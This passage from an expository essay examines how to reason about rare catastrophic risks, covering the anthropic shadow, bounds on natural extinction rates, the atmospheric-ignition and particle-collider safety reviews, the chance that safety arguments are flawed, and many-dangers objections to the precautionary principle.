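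Sometimes the harm has already happened and nobody noticed. If the reservoir's flaw has a 10 percent chance each year of releasing a poison into the groundwater, and inspectors detect only one release in ten, the chance of a recorded release is 1 percent a year. After 30 years without one, our credence that the flaw exists should be 42.5 percent, not the 4 percent that would be right if inspectors detected every release. Whether "no evidence of harm" is reassuring therefore depends on how hard people looked. A drug company can truthfully say it found no evidence of harm even if it followed up no patients, but the claim offers some reassurance if it followed up ten thousand.

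Conditions may also change after the record begins. Thirty years of carrying cars safely does not establish that a bridge can carry heavy lorries. The old record is still some help, because a bridge that could barely hold cars might have shown signs of weakness by now. How far the record applies depends on whether the change affects whatever would make the bridge fail, and an engineer's assessment is usually a better guide to that than the record.

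Waiting for a catastrophe is a slow way to find out about a danger. Suppose an inspection detects a flaw in a dam as reliably as the water sensor detects a leak. A single clear inspection lowers the engineer's credence in the flaw from 50 percent to about 9.5 percent. If the flaw has a 1 percent chance of bursting the dam each year, it would take about 224 years without a burst to lower that credence as much. Someone who claims that a rare danger would have shown up by now can make a much better case by naming the smaller signs it should have produced and checking for them.

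### Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

A disaster that killed all humans would leave nobody to find evidence of it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this leads scientists to underestimate how often the worst natural catastrophes happen. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could have lived to observe.

Ćirković and colleagues' simplest model concerns a supervolcano that erupts in a given period with probability 0.5. If it erupts, humans survive with probability 0.1. Out of 2,000 such planets, the volcano would erupt on about 1,000, and people would survive on about 100 of those, as well as on the 1,000 without an eruption. Only 100 of the 1,100 planets that still have people, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The real chance of an eruption, 1 in 2, is 5.5 times as high. The gap would be larger if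 survival were less likely. For events that would certainly extinguish humanity, they conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history.

The three researchers say the bias affects estimates for hazards that could have killed our ancestors and whose frequency scientists infer mainly from traces on Earth. Their examples are asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, exploding stars and very strong solar flares. Evidence from elsewhere reduces the problem. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a black hole will hit the Earth from what they know about nearby stars, without relying on the Earth's own survival. The Moon preserves craters better than the Earth does, but scientists cannot yet date enough of them precisely. The researchers also cite this bias as an objection to one argument for the safety of particle colliders, which relies on how long the Earth and the Moon have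 lasted.

Other writers think the anthropic shadow is an illusion. A forum post called *Against Anthropic Shadow* argued this, while warning that its conclusions were extremely uncertain, and Thomas (2024) argued it at length in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. Thomas accepts that survivors will tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true rate would suggest. But he points out that survival is evidence of a low rate, because the inhabitants of planets with frequent deadly eruptions rarely last long. He argues that the two effects cancel, so the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

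Suppose the people of some planet have a 0.1 chance of surviving any eruption. They find a record of one eruption in eleven periods, and wonder whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among a million planets with the higher chance, about 537 would have exactly one eruption in eleven periods and survive it, compared with about 38,554 among a million with the lower chance. The record is therefore about 72 times as probable if the chance is 1 in 11, which is also the frequency they observed. The probability of surviving the eruption is the same on both kinds of planet, so it drops out of the comparison, and the result would be the same if the eruption had been harmless.

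The factor of 5.5 compares a known rate with the history that survivors would typically find. A person reading the geological record has a different problem, because they know the history and want to infer the rate. Similarly, knowing how often a leak sets off the water sensor is different from knowing how often an alarm means a leak.

Much of the shadow's appeal comes from examples like one that Thomas discusses. A woman fishes a pond with a net whose holes are six inches wide. She catches only fish longer than six inches, but her catch is no evidence about smaller ones, because the net could not have held them. Thomas then changes the story so that the woman knows that someone familiar with the pond designed the net to catch every fish in it. She still could not have caught a small fish, but the large holes are now good evidence that there are none. Her conclusion should depend on all her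 evidence, including the net's design, more than on which fish she could have caught.

Survivorship bias can still make something look safer than it is. Suppose a researcher seeks out ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has died of a heart attack. This isn't evidence that the diet is healthy, because the researcher would have found such people even if it were unhealthy. If the researcher had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random, and all of them had reached 100, that would be strong evidence in its favour. To tell these cases apart, we have to ask how the survivors came to be in the sample.

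Thomas argues that people on Earth are in no worse position than an outside observer to estimate how often catastrophes happen. He imagines Jack, who lives on a planet with supervolcanoes, and Jill, who studies that planet from Mars. Jill would have existed even if everyone on Jack's planet had died, so no anthropic shadow affects her. Both know the same geological history and the same odds of surviving an eruption. If Jill should conclude that eruptions are about as frequent as in the geological record, Thomas sees no reason for Jack to conclude otherwise, since all Jack knows that she doesn't is that he is Jack.

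This last step depends on how people should reason from facts about who and where they are, and philosophers disagree about that. The number of people who ever live depends on whether a fatal eruption happens, and some theories hold that a person should take this into account before treating volcanoes like coin flips. Thomas thinks that in ordinary situations we should match our credences to known chances, regardless of what someone with no idea who they were would believe. He grants that this view is likely to be controversial. But his arithmetic shows that nobody can correct a historical frequency simply by multiplying it by 5.5.

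### How long humans have lasted

Humanity's survival is probably the longest safety record anyone has used to bound a risk. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses fossil evidence that anatomically modern humans have existed for about 200,000 years to put an upper limit on the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes together. That limit covers causes nobody has thought of, which a list of known hazards could not.

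If the yearly rate of extinction is a constant μ, the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). At a rate of 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat higher rates as almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten, so they think the true rate is probably lower. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, reduces the 1 in 87,000 limit to 1 in 870,000. The rule of three, applied to 200,000 years, gives an upper limit of 1 in 67,000. As with the reservoir, only someone who began with a very strong belief in a high rate could still hold it.

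They also considered the survivorship problem. Perhaps a species needs a long time to develop language, writing and science. If so, anyone able to study fossils would find a long history behind them even if extinction were very likely. In one of their models, this development happens by chance, at a constant and possibly very slow rate. Correcting for the problem raises the limits by less than a factor of two, even if the development would normally take billions of years.

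Where extinction is likely, the few species that develop science must do so unusually early. Suppose a species typically lasts 1,000 years and would take a million years on average to develop science. The rare species that succeed will do so after about 1,000 years, so their scientists will find that their species has a short history, whereas human scientists find a long one.

The correction becomes large only if early development is almost impossible, for example if science always takes at least 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible, because some human groups in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The limits therefore hold even with the correction, and Thomas argues that no correction is needed, because a long period of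 development is itself evidence that extinction is rare.

Evidence that does not depend on human survival is consistent with them. One of the higher estimates for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species each year, which means a typical species has about a 1 in 560,000 chance of going extinct in a given year. *Homo erectus*, an earlier human species, lasted more than 1.7 million years. Mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million years.

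The 1 in 14,000 limit means that natural causes have less than a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next century. If the 19 percent median from the Oxford survey that Torres cites were even roughly right, nearly all of that risk would come from dangers that people have created or made worse. But the limit applies only to extinction. A plague that killed half of all humans could have struck several times in 200,000 years without ending the species.

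It also covers only dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Modern travel could spread a natural disease much further than it would have gone in the Stone Age. But the long record is still some help. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must hold that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the strictest limit is right. People can investigate that claim by studying travel, crowding and medicine.

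For nuclear weapons, most of the 200,000 years are irrelevant. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in that year alone would have been over four times their most cautious limit. The comparison is rough, because Kennedy's figure was a personal estimate rather than an observed frequency. At least two countries have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and 77 years without a nuclear war between such countries is a short record. By the rule of three, it gives an upper limit of about 4 percent a year on the chance of such a war.

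## How physicists ruled out disasters that had never occurred

Physicists have more than once had to decide whether something they planned to do might destroy the world. They could not rely on a track record, because a single failure would have killed everyone. Instead, they had to work out how the disaster would happen and what traces it would have left if it had ever occurred naturally.

### Setting fire to the air

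In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley about the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the bomb made nitrogen nuclei hot enough to fuse, the energy released would heat more air and fuse more nitrogen. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train that summer to discuss the problem with a senior colleague, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the first bomb would not produce the necessary temperature or pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so his estimate still rested on theory when the bomb went off in July 1945.

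Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a classified report the following year. A fire keeps going only if it produces heat faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and then break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts. The fragments share this energy with nearby nuclei and, more slowly, with electrons. The hot electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which leave the hot region without heating the air around it because air is transparent to them.

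When the three did not know a value, they assumed one that made disaster more likely. They assumed that every fusion released the full 17.7 million electronvolts. In the more pessimistic of their two versions, they also assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they came close enough to touch, ignoring the electric repulsion that normally keeps them apart. The energy losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

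They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. It shrinks as the air gets hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees, but a nuclear bomb heats the air to a few million. According to the summary of the report in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, only a bomb with a volume of over 1,000 cubic metres could reach the higher temperature. In a fireball that large, the X-rays would also collide with electrons on their way out and carry off even more energy.

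Konopinski and his colleagues left open a remote chance that the burning could spread in a more complicated way than they had modelled. They asked for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen fuse. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less easily than Teller's group had assumed. In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, about 2,500 times as powerful as the first atomic bomb, without igniting the air.

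The best-known figure for the risk probably did not come from the calculation. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have stopped the bomb if the chance of destroying the world had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2000), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a paper on collider safety, found nothing in the 1946 report from which anyone could have derived a probability. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe's own view was that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, wonders how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of Compton's quotations repeat his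 memoir almost word for word.

### Black holes, vacuum decay and strangelets

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that it might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he mentioned another danger, a particle called a strangelet. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), his reply seems to have started the public alarm. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the possible disasters.

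In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues assessed the risk of black holes by calculating how strong gravity would be in a collision. On a scale where 1 means a black hole, they got 10⁻²², even when they assumed that all the collision's energy was squeezed into an unrealistically small space. The argument's weakness is that it relies on the theory of gravity being right at very short distances. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's reasons for thinking that present-day accelerators could not make black holes. If space has extra dimensions, gravity might be much stronger at very short distances, and a collider might make microscopic black holes.

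The second danger was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, just as a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hill is not at the lowest point. A violent enough collision might knock a tiny region into the lower state, and the change would then spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues thought theory alone could not give a convincing limit on this danger, so they turned to cosmic rays, fast particles in space that collide with one another and with stars and planets.

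In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's had already occurred in the part of the universe from which vacuum decay could have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime. If none of the 10⁴⁷ natural collisions triggered vacuum decay, the chance that one of RHIC's would is roughly 2 × 10¹¹ divided by 10⁴⁷, or 2 × 10⁻³⁶. That figure is for iron nuclei. Gold is much rarer in cosmic rays, so the limit for gold is weaker, at 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

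Strangelets took up most of the review. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contains many strange quarks. If such matter is more stable than ordinary matter, a strangelet might convert the nuclei it touches, grow, and eventually consume the Earth. For this to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, tiny lumps of it would have to last long enough to reach other nuclei, and a collision between gold nuclei would have to be able to make one. The lump would also have to be negatively charged, because nuclei are positively charged and would repel a positive lump. Jaffe and colleagues gave separate reasons for thinking each of these conditions unlikely.

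They also pointed to the Moon, where cosmic rays hit the surface directly because there is no atmosphere. About 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei have taken place there in five billion years without turning the Moon into strange matter.

But a cosmic ray that reaches the Moon hits a stationary nucleus. The debris keeps moving, as when a speeding car hits a parked one, and a fast strangelet might break up in the lunar rock before it could settle. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris can end up nearly at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where some of the debris would also be slow. Clouds of gas would sweep up the strangelets and form stars, and each star that contained strangelets would explode in something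 like a supernova. Since supernovae are rare, dangerous strangelets must be rare too.

This argument has a gap too, because a strangelet might last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay long before it could enter a star. Dar and his co-authors granted that somebody can always invent an "ad hoc" hypothesis to defeat such reasoning. Jaffe and colleagues rightly replied that these hypotheses would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. At worst, a special assumption would make the Moon's survival equally likely whether or not dangerous strangelets were possible. Our credence in the danger would then remain very low, as the theoretical arguments had already made it.

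### How small is small enough?

Dar and his co-authors put the chance of catastrophe over RHIC's ten-year life at less than 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million, and concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this does not follow, because a risk of 1 in 50 million per decade makes destruction more likely than not over 500 million years.

Kent also multiplied the limit by the world's population of six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths. He thought nobody would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, so the limit was not reassuring by itself. The most cautious of the Brookhaven panel's own limits allowed 60,000 expected deaths. For comparison, Kent used British rules on nuclear waste, which call for continued efforts to reduce a risk until it is below one in a million a year, typically for accidents that would kill fewer than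 ten people. For an accident that would kill everyone on Earth, the same standard would require a risk well below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

The limit was only an upper bound, and Kent accepted that the true risk was zero if current theory was right. But he argued that anyone who offers only the limit as reassurance should be willing to go ahead even if the risk were that high. In the first draft of their review, the Brookhaven panel had called a limit of 1 in 5,000 "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they withdrew such remarks and relied on theory. Kent thought this defensible, but as far as he knew, the government had approved RHIC based on the first draft, and nobody had asked it to reconsider.

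RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised the survivorship problem as an objection to relying on the Earth's own survival. For black holes and strangelets, they looked instead at other planets and very old stars, whose destruction people on Earth could have survived and noticed. Vacuum decay would destroy observers as soon as they could see it, so for that risk they used the age of the Earth. If vacuum decay often wiped out large regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. They concluded that such a catastrophe strikes a given place less than once in a billion years. They read the Brookhaven review as showing that nature produces the relevant collisions at least a thousand times as often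 as accelerators do, so they put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, Kent (2005) replied that the Earth's late formation is no evidence about disasters that can destroy only existing planets. Planets that form early and planets that form late have the same chance of lasting their first 4.6 billion years. He added that under more cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand might be only ten. If Thomas is right that survival is itself evidence of a low rate, Tegmark and Bostrom did not need their correction.

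### The Large Hadron Collider

By 2008 the European laboratory CERN had nearly finished the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would reach much higher energies than RHIC. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, reported that over 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least the energy of an LHC collision have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC's two main detectors would each record about 10¹⁷ collisions, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme on Earth about a hundred thousand times. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so the number there is about a billion. For all the stars in the visible universe, the number is about 10³¹.

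Ellis and colleagues accepted that a cosmic ray's debris moves faster than a collider's, so they did not rely on these totals alone. For black holes they gave further arguments, drawing on a detailed study by the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. In theory, a microscopic black hole would evaporate almost at once. If that is wrong, most of those that cosmic rays create would carry an electric charge, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them despite their speed. Billions would have built up inside both by now, yet neither shows any visible effect.

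A neutral black hole could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop it. If such black holes could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, and astronomers can see plenty of old ones. The survivorship problem does not arise for such distant stars.

When Ellis and colleagues assessed the risk from strangelets, they had data from RHIC itself, which the Brookhaven panel had lacked. The mixture of particles from RHIC's gold collisions matched what a furnace at about 1.6 trillion degrees would produce. A strangelet would fall apart at some tens of billions of degrees, so Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of making one to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace. Strangelets also need a high density of protons and neutrons, and that density falls as the collision energy rises, so the higher-energy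 LHC should be less likely than RHIC to produce them. Physicists could check the furnace model again with the LHC's first thousand heavy-ion collisions.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, and Ellis and colleagues found no basis for any conceivable threat. Both statements depend on the reasoning behind them being correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they give its probability only on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability people need is then

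P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true.

Suppose a safety report gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in ten thousand. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to the overall probability. The possibility that the argument is sound adds only about one in a billion, so the total is about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report.

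This matters mainly for very small probabilities. If the report had estimated 10 percent, the same chance of a flaw would hardly have changed the answer.

To judge how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields. Journals retract only about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2 percent of cases, even though lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, largely from rounding or copying. The strangelet argument by Dar and his co-authors took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of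 being flawed, which is over a hundred thousand times the upper limit they had calculated for the risk.

These rates are only a rough guide to physics. Most rounding errors don't change a paper's conclusion, and Ord and colleagues grant that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. But they also cite the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb test, in which designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. An error of that size in the atmospheric calculation would have eliminated a safety factor of 1.6. The conclusion would probably have survived anyway, because real fireballs are tens of thousands of times cooler than the temperature at which the factor is that low.

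The formula also includes P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The answer depends heavily on this value, but Ord and colleagues admit that "we really have very little idea" what it is for the LHC. The table changes only this guess, keeping the one in a billion and the one in a thousand from the example above.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of catastrophe |
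|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues think it would be overconfident to assume, without further argument, that disaster is very unlikely if the LHC's safety case is flawed. For illustration, they suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and that the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With a world population of 6.5 billion, the chance of disaster if the case is flawed would then have to be below 0.15 percent, and they do not see what justifies such confidence.

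A sceptic can reply that a mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger. If a student makes an error in proving that a bridge will hold, the bridge does not become weaker. When an argument fails, we should return to the credence that the rest of our evidence supports, and for a disaster that needs several unlikely things to be true at once, that may be far below 0.15 percent. The formula cannot settle this disagreement, but it does show that a report's estimate of one in a billion is too low unless the chance of a flaw, or the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, is extremely small.

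Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments, and they praise the black hole analysis for doing so. If three arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be 1 in a billion. But arguments about the same physics often share assumptions. Kent warned that if the theory of strangelets is wrong, the limits based on the Moon and the stars may be wrong too, because physicists used that theory to derive them.

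The physicists dismissed these dangers by working out the mechanism and checking its consequences against observation, not because the dangers were imaginary. Nobody had ever seen a strangelet or a microscopic black hole, but nobody had directly detected the evaporation that was supposed to make such black holes harmless either. Rejecting anything unobserved would therefore have counted against the main reason for thinking the LHC was safe. So Ellis and colleagues also asked what would follow if black holes did not evaporate, and used observations of stars to answer.

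## The unlimited supply of imaginable dangers

Dar and his co-authors granted that somebody can always invent another hypothesis to get around a safety argument. Critics of precaution use the same fact to argue against people who give warnings. They argue that since anyone can make up a danger, nobody has good reason to act on any particular one.

A 2014 commentary in Project Syndicate argues against the view that governments must prevent every unacceptable disaster, whatever the cost and however uncertain the danger. The writer lists asteroids, plagues, wars, droughts, volcanic eruptions, rising or falling temperatures, and the loss of clean air and water, and adds that people can imagine many more. No government can prevent all of them regardless of cost, and a drastic remedy may make a disaster worse.

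Written out in full, the objection runs like this:

1. Someone wants to act against a danger because nobody can rule it out.
2. Nobody can rule out endlessly many other dangers either.
3. If a reason justifies acting in one case, it justifies acting in every case where it applies equally well.
4. So this person must act against all the other dangers too.
5. That is impossible, because the cost would have no limit and some of the dangers call for opposite actions.
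6. So the fact that nobody can rule out a danger does not justify acting against it.

A government might manage the cost by addressing the worst dangers first, but dangers that call for opposite actions are harder to handle. If one imagined disaster follows from building a dam and another from not building it, no amount of money will protect against both.

This argument is hard to fault when all we know about a danger is that it is possible. But people often go further and conclude that nobody has any reason to act against the danger they are discussing, which follows only if its being possible was the only reason anyone had.

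### The many-gods objection

Philosophers know this problem best from a dispute about religion. In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think he probably doesn't exist. Believing requires little sacrifice, and if God exists, believers gain eternal happiness. If that happiness has infinite value, any chance of gaining it has infinite expected value, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity.

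The French philosopher Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason in the same way. Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* explains the reply. If one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected value, and Pascal's argument gives no reason to prefer one over the other. It still counts against atheism, which offers only a finite reward. But an atheist can add a god who saves only people who don't believe in any god. If there is any chance that this god exists, atheism has infinite expected value too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mention a similar invention, a "perverse master" who punishes those who bet on him.

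Duncan thinks this version of the objection is too ambitious. He imagines an urn with one white marble and 999,999 black ones. One lottery ticket wins if a black marble is drawn, and another wins if the white one is drawn. Anybody would choose the first ticket, even if the prize were infinite happiness. But with that prize, both tickets have the same infinite expected value, so their expected values don't reflect the difference in probability, which obviously matters.

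His remedy is to give salvation an enormous but finite value. The choice between Christianity and atheism then depends almost entirely on whether the god who saves Christians is more probable than the god who saves atheists. If the first had a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the second 1 in a million, Christianity would be worth about a thousand times as much as atheism. To defeat Pascal, a critic would have to argue that the rival god is at least as probable, not just invent one. Duncan goes on to argue this, partly by questioning the New Testament's reliability as testimony.

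Disasters on Earth do finite harm, so the same lesson applies to them. An invented danger that favours the opposite choice cancels a real one only if its probability multiplied by its harm is about as large as the real danger's.

### Manson's invented catastrophe

In 2002 the philosopher Neil Manson used the many-gods objection against the precautionary principle, a family of rules in environmental policy that permit or require protective action before a danger is scientifically proven. Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that, on Manson's analysis, every version of the principle has three parts. A damage condition describes the harm an activity might do, a knowledge condition specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the harm, and a remedy states what they should do about it. For example, a rule might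 require the government to suspend sales of a pesticide if laboratory studies suggest it kills bees.

Manson then filled in the parts to get what he called the catastrophe principle, in which the harm is a catastrophe and the knowledge condition is only that the catastrophe be possible. This rule contradicts itself, because the remedy might also lead to a catastrophe. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, repeats Manson's example. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist governments to power, which could start a nuclear war. The rule therefore forbids both cutting emissions and not cutting them.

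This refutes the catastrophe principle, but it is weaker as an argument against cutting emissions. Suppose the depression has a 5 percent chance, the militarists have a 5 percent chance of taking power if there is a depression, and war has a 10 percent chance if they do. The whole chain then has a 1 in 4,000 chance, which is too high to ignore for a nuclear war. But unchecked warming could also damage economies and cause wars, so a government would have to ask which policy makes war more likely. Manson's story is then no longer a paradox, and economists and historians can look for evidence about each step.

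Supporters of precaution can also strengthen the knowledge condition. Boyer-Kassem, in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a version of the principle that applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which an activity could lead to catastrophe. This requirement excludes many invented dangers, although Manson's story might meet it, since economic depressions have helped extremists win power before.

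Turner and Hartzell object that nobody has said how much evidence is enough. If the rule requires very little, Manson's problem returns. If it requires a lot, people can't use it where the science is uncertain, which is the situation the precautionary principle was meant for. Weak evidence also makes it hard to choose a remedy, because someone who barely understands how a harm would come about can't tell which measures would prevent it. Turner and Hartzell consider requiring only cost-effective measures, but point out that finding these takes the kind of cost-benefit analysis the principle was supposed to replace. They suspect that the principle is plausible only while it stays vague.

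Their objection is strong against a rule with a single threshold, below which people do nothing and above which they must act. But the amount of precaution can rise with the evidence. A faint suspicion about a pesticide may justify a £20,000 study, while several good studies may justify a ban. Anyone who reasons this way accepts that probabilities matter, as Duncan's lottery tickets also suggest.

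Some defenders of precaution rely openly on Pascal's reasoning. Haller, in *A Prudential Argument for Precaution under Uncertainty and High Risk*, uses a parallel argument to persuade people who feel no moral duty to avoid catastrophe. But Haller begins with models of global systems that predict a catastrophe if certain activities continue. Although uncertain, these models are evidence for one particular danger, whereas no such model supports Manson's chain of events.

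The economist William Nordhaus made a similar complaint in a debate with fellow economist Martin Weitzman, who had argued that a small chance of extreme warming might dominate climate policy. If everyone reasoned like that, Nordhaus warned, we would "drown in a sea of anxiety". Rendall answers that for most actions we have no more reason to fear acting than not acting. Climate change is different because a well-understood mechanism makes high concentrations of greenhouse gases more dangerous than low ones. He thinks nuclear war is similar, and that few other dangers are at present.

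Rendall illustrates a difficulty with his own answer using an example adapted from the philosopher Jon Elster. Television broadcasts might attract visitors from space, who might destroy the Earth or save it from something else. These two chances are unlikely to be exactly equal. Should a faint hunch that destruction is more likely decide whether a station broadcasts *The Simpsons*?

The size of the difference matters. Suppose the chance of destruction is one in a trillion and the chance of rescue is 10 percent lower. The difference is one in ten trillion, or less than a thousandth of one expected death among eight billion people. A station could reasonably ignore that. Whether it could do so is less clear if we also count everyone who might live in the distant future, because some philosophers multiply such tiny probabilities by enormous populations.

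### Possibilities without limit

Even if the opposite demands cancel out, people can still construct an unlimited number of mere possibility arguments, as Hansson (2005) observes in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, a paper on nanotechnology. Almost any action could start a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. He thinks we should usually leave such possibilities out of a decision unless we have reason to find them more credible for one option than for another.

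Hansson accepts some arguments from bare possibility. In his example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly made pistol and, for fun, prepares to fire it at his own head. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. The warning is convincing because he loses nothing by putting the pistol down, and it is hard to think of a way that doing so would kill him.

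He also gives a conversation in which one person warns a smoker that cigarettes can kill. The smoker raises the objection from unlimited dangers, replying that, according to the newspapers, eggs, meat and milk can be deadly too, and nobody can give up everything. The first speaker answers, without trying to show that eggs are harmless, that the dangers of these foods are uncertain, whereas about half of smokers die early from smoking. The smoker was right that "can kill" alone isn't reason enough to give something up, since it would rule out these foods too, but the first speaker had better evidence and only needed to mention it.

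Hansson proposes two tests for mere possibility arguments, both of which involve looking for rival possibilities. He wants to stop people from considering only the possibilities already brought to their attention, or from picking out those that support what they already believe. A critic can pick selectively as easily as someone giving a warning, by choosing the silliest dangers for comparison.

### How many dangers can be likely at once

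Probability theory limits how many imagined dangers can be likely, though the limit depends on whether they can happen together.

Hypotheses are mutually exclusive if no two of them can both be true. Only one disease can be the first to kill a million people next century, so "it will be influenza" and "it will be cholera" exclude each other. The probabilities of mutually exclusive hypotheses cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1 percent each, and at most a million can have a probability of one in a million.

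Infinitely many mutually exclusive hypotheses can each have a probability above zero. For example, the first could have a probability of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and the total would never exceed 1. But they can't all have the *same* probability above zero, because enough copies of any positive number, however small, add up to more than 1. Someone who claims that infinitely many mutually exclusive dangers are all equally likely must therefore give each a probability of zero.

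Most dangers do not exclude one another. A country can have an earthquake, an epidemic and a banking crisis in the same century, so their probabilities can add up to more than 1. If 300 dangers each have a 1 percent chance of happening in a century, the total is 3, which means we should expect about three of them to happen.

The historical record limits how many such dangers a list can plausibly contain. If each of the 300 dangers has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given century, and they are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The table gives the same calculation for lists of different lengths.

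| Independent dangers, each with a 1% chance per century | Expected number per century | Chance that none happens in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 3 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

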